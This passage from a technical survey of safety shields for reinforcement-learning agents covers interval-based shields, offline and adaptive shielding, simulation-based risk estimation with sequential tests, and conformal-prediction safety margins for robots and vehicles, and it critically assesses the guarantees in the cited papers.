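| Media streaming | 1,040 | Using the fast download more than 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
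| Media streaming with random danger | 2,222 | A danger level above 20 | 50% |
| Gridworld | 225 | Entering a cell with a bomb | 50% |
| Gridworld with medics | 4,950 | Hitting a bomb and not spending two consecutive steps with a medic soon afterwards | 1% |
| Pacman | 4,624 | Being caught by the ghost | 5% |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | Being caught by the ghost | 50% |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. As the number of samples increased, the rewards of agents with robust shields approached those of agents with shields built from the exact probabilities. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, for example in slippery Pacman. Shields built from point estimates did not have this problem, but unlike the robust ones, they often broke the limits.

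The theorem is stronger evidence here than the measurements. Fifteen episodes for each of three random seeds are enough to detect a shield that grossly exceeds a 50% limit, the limit used in four of the six tasks, but far too few to confirm a limit of 1%. A policy with a true violation rate of 3% would have no violations in 45 episodes about a quarter of the time.

The amount of data is also a practical obstacle. At 20,000 samples per action, the small gridworld alone requires 22.5 million simulated steps. The simulator must also be able to start in any state, including those right next to a bomb. The operator of a real warehouse can't put the robot in every dangerous situation thousands of times.

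### Data from a fixed log

An operator who cannot experiment can use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from existing records without further interaction with the environment. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield for this setting from a fixed data set, a known transition graph and a list of safe target states and unsafe states. The method uses Hoeffding intervals for simplicity and computes the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state or fails to reach a target. The shield permits an action if this risk is below a threshold.

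Their theorem states that, with the chosen confidence, every permitted action also meets the threshold in the true environment if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The threshold applies separately in each state, so the theorem does not limit the risk of a whole run. It also requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. In states without one, the shield in the experiments permitted the action closest to the threshold and any others within a small margin of it.

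Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with two existing methods that try to improve on the policy that produced the data. One, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the data set contains too few examples of an action. Copying makes sense only if the old policy was safe, so they also applied the shield to it.

They tested the combination on a set of random MDPs with 50 states, a boat near a waterfall (26 states), a walk across a frozen lake with holes (64 states) and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. The risk threshold was 1% in Pacman and 20% in the others, and the confidence level was 90%. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs. With small data sets, the shielded methods did better by both measures. In Pacman, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever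 the size of the data set. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods mostly reached similar rewards.

The risk guarantee may not explain these gains. On the frozen lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so the total error of 10% covers up to 768 transitions. After 100 observations of a move, the Hoeffding half-width is still about 22 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk threshold of 20%. With a small data set, many states probably had no action that met the threshold, so the shield was only choosing the least risky actions. Judging by the rewards, this can be very useful, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The intervals are also centred on estimates smoothed towards equal probabilities, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequencies, and the two can differ greatly when there is little data.

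They judged safety from the rewards too. In these benchmarks only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a negative average reward proves that a policy sometimes reaches one. But a positive average doesn't show that the policy's risk is below the threshold, because the rewards for success can outweigh the penalties.

In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the old policy did worse as the data set grew. More data narrowed the intervals, so more actions met the fixed threshold, including some that should have stayed blocked. A threshold that works well with wide intervals can be too lenient with narrow ones, because the width of the intervals provided part of the protection.

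### Updating the shield during learning

Without a simulator or a log, the agent has to collect the data itself, and it needs protection while doing so. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume a known transition graph and let the agent and the shield learn together. The program counts the transitions as the agent explores, and after every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the model and builds a new shield.

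A cautious shield can block the exploration needed to improve it. At first every interval is wide, so almost every action looks dangerous, including the safe ones. If the shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried along with those known to be high-risk, the agent never collects the data that would show the untried ones to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let exploration bypass the shield. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking a random action from the full list, including blocked actions. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes.

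Because of the bypass, no guarantee covers training. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one unchecked random action is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Random actions are often harmless, but a single one near a cliff can cause an accident. The bypass is acceptable only where the operator can tolerate some accidents during training, and Brorholt and colleagues aim for few violations rather than none.

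Rebuilding the shield as new data arrive also weakens its statistical guarantee. A 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance, and recomputing it gives it more chances to miss. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some true probabilities, common intervals such as Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson are certain to miss eventually if the designer keeps recomputing them forever, however small the error allowance. Collecting data until the shield permits the ramp makes the problem worse, because the designer is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Kueffner and colleagues found this error in the correctness proofs of six earlier works, including the source of the estimators that Brorholt and colleagues use.

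For a fixed number of updates, the repair widens the interval only modestly. With ten updates, the designer can allow each a tenth of the error, which increases the Hoeffding half-width for the short ramp from 9.6 to 12.2 percentage points. If the number of updates is unlimited, the shares have to shrink so that their sum stays within the total, but not too quickly. If each share is half the previous one and updates come at regular intervals, ln(2/τ) grows as fast as n, and the interval never narrows to the true value.

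A more efficient fix is a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value, no matter how long the series runs or when the designer stops. The method takes into account that successive estimates share most of their data, so their errors are correlated. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, their best methods needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the only earlier method they considered sound.

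Brorholt and colleagues mostly used a different kind of interval, which adjusts a starting guess as data arrive and has no stated confidence level. Their results are therefore evidence about how adaptive shields behave in practice. The results vary widely between tasks. In one task, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The final policies of agents trained without a shield were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, and the adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%.

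The adaptive shield did not help in an aircraft task, where the agent must keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes with the shield and in 7.3% without a shield, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first found a mediocre route and then used it often. The intervals along this route became narrow, so its worst-case risk looked lower than that of less familiar routes, and the shield kept the agent on it even if a safer route existed. For most of training, no action met the threshold, so the shield permitted the action that looked safest and any close to it. More frequent updates made the result worse, with 12.9% of episodes unsafe when updates came every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when they came every 2,000.

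This failure is consistent with the theory, because an upper limit on risk can be correct for every action and still rank the actions wrongly. The limit is higher for actions that are more dangerous and for actions the agent has tried less. The ranking matters most when no action meets the threshold, which is also when the guarantee no longer holds.

The horizon turned out to matter as much as the estimates. In a task called crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other brings more reward but can lead to an accident. Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps the shield looked ahead and measured the final policies:

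| Look-ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, shielding with a horizon of up to 75 steps left 40.1% of episodes unsafe, the same as without a shield. Most of the danger was evidently beyond the horizon when the agent reached the fork, and by the time it was within the horizon, the agent could no longer change roads. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the shield's risk calculation covered the whole road, and the shield blocked it. Better estimates would not have helped at the shorter horizons, because even the exact risk over 75 steps leaves out whatever happens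 later. The horizon has to reach from the last point where the agent can still avoid the harm to the point where the harm occurs.

In the gravity task, safety improved gradually as the horizon grew, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. The threshold stayed at 5%, so the total risk over 200 steps had to stay within the same limit as the risk over six. Lengthening the horizon without raising the threshold therefore requires a lower risk per step.

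## Estimating risk by simulated runs

The interval calculation needs a table of every state, and many systems have far too many states for one. A real robot's state includes its speed and the tilt of its load, which can take any value within a range. A shield can do without the table by simulating only the futures that start from the current state. This is statistical model checking: a program simulates many runs, counts the violations, and estimates the risk with a stated statistical error. At each decision, the shield does the following:

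1. It copies the current state into a simulator or a learned model.
2. It simulates m runs of H steps each. Every run starts with the proposed action and then follows the backup policy.
3. It counts the runs that violate the safety specification.
4. It permits the action if the count is low enough. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The simulated runs follow the backup policy because the shield can hand over control right after the proposed action. They therefore test whether the backup policy could still keep the system safe from that point. If a safer backup policy exists, the estimate is higher than the smallest achievable risk, so the shield is conservative.

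The computation required grows with the number of runs and steps simulated, but not with the number of states. Simulation is therefore a poor choice for small models. In Goodall and Belardinelli's timings for RECREG, a shield for a small Pacman game with 8,124 states handled about 250 steps per second when it calculated the risks exactly, and about 27 when it simulated 10,000 runs per decision.

### How many runs are enough

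Violations in simulated runs are like drops in the robot's log, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them too. Setting its half-width equal to the largest acceptable error e and solving for the number of runs gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

| Largest error e | Runs for δ = 5% | Runs for δ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percentage points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.8 million | 2.6 million |

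Raising the confidence of an estimate takes far fewer extra runs than reducing its error. This helps because a shield makes a new estimate at every decision, and any of them can be wrong. By the union bound, a δ of 0.005% per decision keeps the chance of any wrong estimate in 1,000 decisions to at most 5%. For an error of one percentage point, lowering δ from 5% to 0.005% raises the number of runs per estimate from 18,445 to about 53,000.

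Far fewer runs are enough if the shield permits an action only when no run ends in a violation. If the true risk is p or more, the chance that all m runs are safe is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With p and δ both at 1%, 459 runs bring this chance below δ. But the rule blocks many acceptable actions. An action with a risk of 0.5%, half the threshold, would pass only about one time in ten.

Even this rule needs too many runs when the threshold is very low. In their work on Gaussian-process shields, Goodall and Belardinelli consider a threshold of 0.001% per step with δ at 1%. They say this requires about 46,000 runs per decision, but their formula gives about 460,000.

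### Stopping early

The risk is usually well above or below the acceptable limit, so a small number of runs can settle the decision. If 20 of the first 40 runs end in a drop, there is no point in simulating thousands more. However, if a designer keeps recomputing an ordinary confidence interval until the answer looks clear, the chance of error is higher than the interval's stated confidence level implies. The same problem arises when a designer keeps updating a shield. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, accounts for this repeated checking.

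The designer chooses two risk levels. Let p₁ = 6% be the threshold, and let p₀ = 4% be a level at which the shield should nearly always permit the action. After m runs with d violations, the test calculates how many times more probable these results are at a risk of p₁ than at p₀:

L = (p₁/p₀)ᵈ · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ᵐ⁻ᵈ

L starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 1.5, and each safe run multiplies it by about 0.98. The shield blocks the action once L reaches 100 and permits it once L falls to 1/100. The shield therefore needs at least 219 runs to permit the action, even if all of them are safe, but it can block the action after 12 runs if all of them are violations.

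These limits keep the probability of each kind of error at or below 1%. Any sequence of results that leads to permission is at most 1/100 as probable when the risk is 6% as when it is 4%. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 when the risk is 4%, so the probability of wrongly permitting an action with a risk of 6% is at most 1/100. The same argument with the two risks swapped limits the probability of wrongly blocking an action with a risk of 4%.

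The average number of runs depends on the true risk:

| True risk | Average number of runs, roughly |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 270 |
| 4% | 1,100 |
| 5% | 2,500 |
| 6% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 45 |

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 2,500 runs every time. The sequential test saves most of these runs when the true risk is far from 5%, but none when it is about 5%. If the true risk is between 4% and 6%, the test may either permit or block the action. A single test can also run much longer than average, but a robot that has to act by a deadline can block the action if the test has not finished. This never makes the robot more likely to permit a dangerous action.

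### Errors in the simulator

More runs bring the estimate closer to the risk in the simulator. If the simulated robot drops its load in 2% of runs and the real one in 5%, the estimate will approach 2% as runs are added. The estimate therefore contains a sampling error, which shrinks with more runs, and a model error, which stays the same.

The usual measure of model error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a simulated step on the steep ramp leaves the load steady with probability 93%, shifts it with probability 6% and drops it with probability 1%, while the true probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%. The largest difference is for the event "the load stays steady", so the distance is three percentage points. Half the sum of the absolute differences across all outcomes is the same.

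Let η be the largest such distance between a simulated step and a real one, over all states and actions. To find out how much the error can grow in H steps, imagine a series of mixed processes. Process h follows the real system for its first h steps and the simulator for the rest, so process 0 is entirely simulated and process H is entirely real. Two neighbouring processes, h − 1 and h, differ only at step h. Before that step they are identical. After it, both follow the simulator, so any given history has the same chance of ending in a violation in either process. The only difference is how step h distributes probability over the next states. Moving at most η of the probability can change the overall chance of a violation by at most η. Going from process 0 to process H takes H such changes, so for any event A

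|P(A in reality) − P(A in the simulator)| ≤ H · η

With η = 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, the simulated risk is within one percentage point of the true risk. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the difference is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so a simulated risk of zero is consistent with any true risk.

A small simulator error can make the risk estimate as wrong as the bound allows. Suppose a robot's motor fails with probability 0.1% per step, and every failure makes the robot drop its load. The simulator omits motor failures but is otherwise perfect, and nothing else causes drops. Every simulated run is then safe, but the real robot drops its load within 1,000 steps with probability 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The true error is often much smaller than the bound, because some mistakes cancel out and others don't affect safety, but a designer who knows only η can't rely on that.

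To stay below a threshold p, the shield therefore has to leave room for both errors:

estimated risk + e + H · η ≤ p

To keep the model error within one percentage point over 1,000 steps, η can be at most 0.00001. A shorter horizon would allow a larger η, but the crossroads task showed that the horizon has to be long enough to include late accidents.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

One response is to include the learning error in the model. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, do this for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics. They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at a new point and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation is larger where there is little data nearby. They use a version called deep kernel learning, in which a neural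 network first transforms the inputs, which can make the predictions more accurate.

The method then divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a state of an interval MDP. The intervals account for random disturbances, errors in the learned model, and differences between points in the same cell. An algorithm deletes the actions whose worst-case risk reaches the threshold and recalculates until nothing changes. If a starting cell's final worst-case risk is below the threshold, the risk from that cell stays below it under every policy that uses only the remaining actions. This guarantee is stronger than one from a separate threshold in every state, because the risk is measured over the whole run that the specification covers, which can be unlimited.

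The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity, and that disturbances have a maximum size. If disturbances had no maximum size, one would eventually push the system out of any bounded region.

Reed and Lahijanian used a threshold of 5%. They simulated a simple two-dimensional system, with and without obstacles, from a million random starting points for 1,000 steps each, and saw no violations with the shield. They also tested an Earth-observing satellite in a detailed simulator. It had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn it, below a maximum speed. The shield chose among 35 actions. The model had 51,450 states and needed 125,000 data points for each mode of operation and 17 hours of computation. They simulated 1,000 satellites choosing actions at random for ten orbits. Every shielded satellite survived, while every unshielded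 one failed well before the end, usually by running out of power.

The guarantee for the satellite covers only the next two one-minute steps. The algorithm found no actions that would keep the satellite safe for all time, and in 20.4% of the states, no action was certain to meet even the two-step specification. In the ten-orbit test, 1,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the shield works in that simulator, but it is separate from the proof. The test also compared the shielded satellites only with unshielded ones that chose actions at random, which were easy to outperform.

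### Predicting without sampling

Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield (2026) checks an action by calculating a distribution over future states, without cells or simulated runs. Its backup is the linear controller mentioned earlier, with that controller's safe region. The shield uses the Gaussian process to predict the state after the proposed action as a normal distribution, then calculates how this distribution moves and spreads over the next N steps under the backup controller. It draws an ellipsoid meant to contain nearly all the probability around each predicted state. The action is permitted only if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one also lies inside the controller's safe region.

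A lower threshold only makes the ellipsoids larger, so it adds no computation. In a timing test on a cart that balances a pole, a 100-step prediction took 6.5 seconds with this method and 116 seconds with 5,000 sampled runs. Even 5,000 runs are far too few for a threshold of 0.001%.

With confidence 1 − δ, the theorem bounds the risk over a whole run by the total tolerance. It assumes that the designer already has the backup controller and its region, that the dynamics are smooth, that the learned model's errors stay within its stated uncertainty, and that the predicted distributions are close to normal. Goodall and Belardinelli checked the last assumption with 5,000 samples per step. The cart-pole predictions mostly passed, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks nearly every prediction more than ten steps ahead was too skewed. Even passing the check is weak evidence about an event with a probability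 of 0.001%, because 5,000 samples would usually miss it.

The formula for the ellipsoids is also flawed because it takes their size from a one-dimensional normal distribution. In four dimensions, as in the cart-pole task, an ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.89% of the probability instead of the intended 99.999%. That size is enough to guard against crossing a single flat boundary at one moment, but the risks add up over several boundaries and many steps.

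They tested the shield on ten control tasks. One comparison was with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which build the safety constraint into learning. Another was with dynamic model predictive shielding, an earlier method that also checks whether a backup controller can recover, but needs to know the exact dynamics. These are average returns at the end of training for four of the tasks, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets:

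| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic predictive shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (0%) | 65.1 (0%) | 152.0 (2.0%) | 171.0 (18.9%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (0%) | 81.2 (0%) | −30.4 (0.5%) | 73.2 (11.6%) |
| Harder obstacle course | 22.9 (0%) | 20.2 (0%) | 15.3 (6.1%) | 34.2 (100%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 (0%) | 1,005 (2.4%) | 624 (100%) |

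The Gaussian-process shield had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten tasks, but it allowed some early in training, when the learned model was still inaccurate and an agent most needs protection. The predictive shield was tested on easier tasks, with no disturbances or sensor noise. On the hopping robot, the Gaussian-process shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, so it came entirely from the backup controller, and the robot never learned to hop. The region where a linear controller can guarantee safety was too small to allow any behavior other than staying upright.

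### RECREG

RECREG (2026) trains its own backup policy, so it doesn't need a ready-made backup controller. It can calculate an action's risk from known transition probabilities or from probabilities it estimates by counting, or it can learn the risk values directly without a model.

For the version that counts, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the risk over a run stays within the tolerance, with a stated confidence, if the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of tries grows in proportion to

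(H/e)² · |S| · ln(|S||A|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and e is now the acceptable model error over H steps. The square comes from the growth of model error. Doubling the horizon halves the error allowed at each step, and halving an estimation error takes four times as much data.

The theorem also assumes that some finite horizon is long enough to reveal every action that is too risky. In practice, the paper suggests raising the horizon until the measured safety is good enough. The formula requires an impractical amount of data even for small problems. One of the paper's tasks is a slippery 20 × 20 grid with lava, five actions and a horizon of four steps. With the paper's error setting of 0.05 percentage points, the agent would have to try every action in every cell billions of times.

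The experiments also depart from the proof by using a running budget, because equal thresholds for every step were too strict. The shield subtracts only the risk of a violation at the current step, so it can count the same allowance twice. In the second warehouse, choosing the steep ramp carries no immediate risk, so a robot with a 5% budget would still have 5% after the ramp. If the load stays steady, the shield would then permit any way of finishing with a risk just under 5%. Together with the 30% risk after a shifted load, the total could approach 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

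Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores safety, and with several methods that learn under constraints. Here are three of their tasks, with the share of unsafe episodes late in training and the average return in brackets:

| Method | Media streaming, limit 4% | Lava grid, limit 5% | Small Pacman, limit 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 100% (−0.02) | 63.2% (0.30) | 60.4% (0.99) |
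| CPO | 4.3% (−23.2) | 1.8% (0.00) | 2.7% (0.49) |
| RECREG, no model | 3.9% (−21.7) | 0.2% (1.00) | 10.6% (0.91) |
| RECREG, estimated model | 1.5% (−22.9) | 0.2% (1.00) | 1.6% (0.06) |
| RECREG, exact model | 4.9% (−21.4) | 0.0% (1.00) | 0.3% (1.00) |

RECREG did well on the lava grid, where CPO was safe but never reached the goal. In Pacman, the agent did worse when it didn't know the exact model. With exact probabilities, it almost always got the food and was almost never caught. With an estimated model, it stayed close to the limit but rarely got the food, and without a model it was caught ten times as often as the limit allows. On a 15 × 15 grid, the two versions that had to learn the risks had unsafe shares between 0.4% and 3.3% under three safety rules. The paper gives the limit for this grid as 1% in its results and 2.5% in its task description, so it is unclear how many of these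 results met it.

### Imagined runs from camera images

Counting states or fitting a Gaussian process to them is impractical when an agent sees only images. Goodall and Belardinelli addressed this case in 2023 with approximate model-based shielding. It uses a neural network that compresses the current image and the recent past into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and any violation. The shield simulates its runs inside this network, without generating images. Its safety argument depends on a bound on the network's error at each step, which training doesn't provide.

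The image-based version of RECREG works in much the same way, simulating 512 runs of 30 or 50 steps and permitting an action if the estimated risk is at most 1%. Estimating the risk to within one percentage point with 99% confidence would take 26,492 runs (see the table of run counts). With 512 runs, the shield can permit an action after five simulated violations. Even if the network is perfect, that result is consistent with a risk of up to about 2.6%. The 1% threshold also applies separately at each step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the thresholds can add up to far more than 100% over an episode.

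They tested both shields on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers. The first rule was to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never get hit. The second was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. DreamerV3 is the learning program on which both shields build, and the penalty method adds a cost for violations to its training:

| Method | Rule 1: score | Rule 1: violations per 10,000 steps | Rule 2: score | Rule 2: violations per 10,000 steps |
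| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with penalties | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| Latent-model shield (2023) | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| CPO | 543 | 23.9 | 342 | 22.0 |

The shields made little difference under the first rule, which mostly describes good play anyway. Under the second rule, they cut violations by a factor of seven to nine without lowering the score. RECREG scored higher than the older shield, but with only five random seeds, this could be chance. In a driving task with hazards, both shields reduced the share of unsafe steps from 5.6% to 0.5% or less, while the return fell from 22 to about 17. Episodes in this task last 1,000 steps, so a shielded vehicle still spent four or five steps per episode in a hazard on average.

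## Calibrating safety margins with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on past cases to set a margin that covers the next error with a chosen probability. It works with any predictor and needs no bound on a learned model's error, though a poor predictor gets a wide margin.

### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the warehouse robot shares its aisles with forklifts that people drive, and a neural network predicts where each forklift will be in one second. The shield has to keep the robot away from the forklift's true future position but has only the prediction, so it needs a margin around it. Let α be the largest acceptable probability that the next error exceeds the margin, here 5%. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

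1. Divide the data into two parts. Train the predictor on one part and hold back the other, the calibration set.
2. Choose a score that measures error. Here it is the distance between the predicted and the true position.
3. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the margin, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

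With 99 calibration errors, (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 40 cm, the shield blocks any action that would bring the robot within 40 cm of the forklift's predicted position.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Ten video frames of one forklift's turn don't count as ten cases, because their errors are more similar to each other than to the error on the next forklift.

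To prove this, we sort the new error together with the 99 old ones. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it is in one of the last five places, which happens with probability 5%. In general, the new error has n + 1 equally likely places and the margin covers at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of them, so the margin covers the new error with probability at least 1 − α. Ties can only increase this probability.

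This argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works or on the shape of the error distribution. The margin also isn't needlessly wide. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that if the errors have a continuous distribution, the probability of covering the next one is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With too few cases, the rule can't give a finite margin. For 18 cases and an α of 5%, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. The chance that the next error exceeds the largest score is 1/19, which is more than 5%, so the margin has to be infinite. A finite margin requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. This means at least 19 cases for an α of 5%, and 99 for an α of 1%.

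### What the average can hide

The 95% averages over calibration sets, but the operator has only one. The margin's coverage, meaning the probability that it covers a new error, depends on how lucky that set was. For continuous errors, the coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

With 99 calibration cases and an α of 5%, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and about 2.5% give coverage below 90%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

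As with the limit on the car's acceleration, a guarantee with a stated confidence requires a larger score. Lindemann and colleagues give a simple correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the level from 1 − α to

1 − α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For 99 cases and 95% confidence, the correction is 12 percentage points. The level is then above 100%, so there is no finite margin until n reaches about 640. The beta distribution gives a much better answer. If the designer uses the second-largest of the 99 errors instead of the fifth-largest, the coverage is at least 95% with a confidence of 96%. These are the smallest calibration sets that allow a finite margin:

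| α | Average guarantee | Guarantee with 95% confidence, exact beta calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 cases | 59 cases |
| 1% | 99 cases | 299 cases |
| 0.1% | 999 cases | 2,995 cases |

The guarantee also averages over states, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change that. Suppose the floor is wet in 4% of cases, and forklifts skid unpredictably when it is. A margin that covers 98% of errors on a dry floor but only 23% on a wet floor still covers 95% overall, even though it fails most often on the wet floor, where the robot most needs it.

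Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. If the operator can list the dangerous conditions in advance, each can have its own calibration set. A set for wet floors needs at least 19 cases, which means collecting about 475 cases in total if 4% are wet. The operator can also divide each error by a second model's estimate of its size. The margin then widens in states where that model predicts larger errors, but the guarantee is still an average over all states.

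### Margins around predicted paths

A robot that plans ahead needs predictions for many future moments. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a planner that places a conformal region around each point of a neural network's forecast and uses these regions to constrain the vehicle's path. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds several confidence levels into a planner that searches for the fastest route.

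Suppose the robot predicts a forklift's path over 20 steps and wants all 20 margins to hold together with probability 95%. The union bound lets the operator divide the allowed failure probability, α = 5%, equally among the steps, so each gets 0.25%. The operator then needs at least 399 recorded paths for a finite margin. With exactly 399, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

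Whole-run calibration avoids this division by giving each recorded path a single score, the largest of its 20 errors. With probability at least 95%, the margin computed from these scores covers the largest error on the next path, and therefore all 20 errors. Only one event needs a guarantee, so all of α is available for it, and 19 paths are enough for a finite margin.

Only whole paths have to be exchangeable, so the errors within a path can depend on each other in any way. They usually are dependent, because after an unexpected turn the forecast is wrong at every later step. The union bound counts this one mistake many times. With a single score, all steps share one margin, which is wasteful because a forecast is usually much better one step ahead than 20 steps ahead. Dividing each error by the typical error for its step reduces this waste, but the typical errors must come from separate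 data.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, extend the single score from one path to a whole drive. Their planner proposes several trajectories for the next four seconds, selects one, and provides an estimate of its clearance, the smallest distance to any other vehicle. The score at each planning moment is the amount by which the estimate exceeded the actual clearance, and the drive's score is the largest of these. They score only the selected trajectory. A planner that compares many candidates tends to select one whose clearance it has overestimated, so a margin calibrated on arbitrary candidates would be too small.

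They tested the method on 300 recorded drives with an α of 10%. With an estimate based on a single predicted future, the calibrated correction was 1.43 m, and 68.7% of plans received a certificate that the vehicles would not overlap. With an average over the worst of many sampled futures, the correction was 0.03 m, and 87.3% of plans received a certificate. The correction was smaller mainly because the second estimate was already cautious, so the share of certified plans is the better measure of the improvement. The clearance bounds held in 93.3% to 96.7% of held-out cases.

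However, each drive contributed only one planning moment, so the experiment didn't test the whole-drive guarantee. The 10% also applies to all drives, including those without a certificate, so if every error fell on a certified plan, 11.5% of the certificates would be wrong (10/87.3).

### Lower bounds for temporal specifications

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for specifications that involve time, assigns each run a number called its robustness. A negative robustness means the run violates the specification, and a positive one measures how far it is from a violation. For the rule "stay at least one metre from every person for five seconds", the robustness is the smallest distance during those five seconds minus one metre. When two rules are combined, the robustness is the smaller of their two values if both must hold, or the larger if either is enough.

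Conformal prediction applies directly to robustness because robustness is a single number. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025), a model uses the current state to predict lower and upper limits for the robustness of the future run. Calibration then adjusts the limits so they contain the true value with a chosen probability. A monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the lower limit falls below zero.

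Operators often change their specifications, and a margin calibrated for one formula is not guaranteed to hold for another. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) calibrates once for a whole family of formulas. The family contains every combination, using "and" and "or", of a fixed list of simple statements such as "the distance stayed above one metre for the last five seconds". A neural network estimates the robustness of each simple statement from camera images. If no estimate is too high by more than c, then the smaller of two estimates (used for "and") and the larger (used for "or") are also too high by at most c. The same margin therefore works for every formula in the family without a union bound.

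Two monitors were compared on a simulated pedestrian crossing. The first estimates the current distances and speeds and reconstructs the recent past from its own earlier estimates. The second directly estimates the robustness of each simple statement. The first gave tighter bounds for rules about short periods, but for long periods the second's bounds were up to four times tighter. Both also achieved the promised coverage on recorded driving data from Waymo.

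Hoxha and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that covers every moment of an episode from one that covers a single moment picked at random. A bound that is wrong at five of the 100 steps in every episode meets a 95% guarantee for random moments, even though every episode contains errors. Those errors could occur at dangerous moments, such as when a pedestrian enters the road.

### Shields that cannot see the true state

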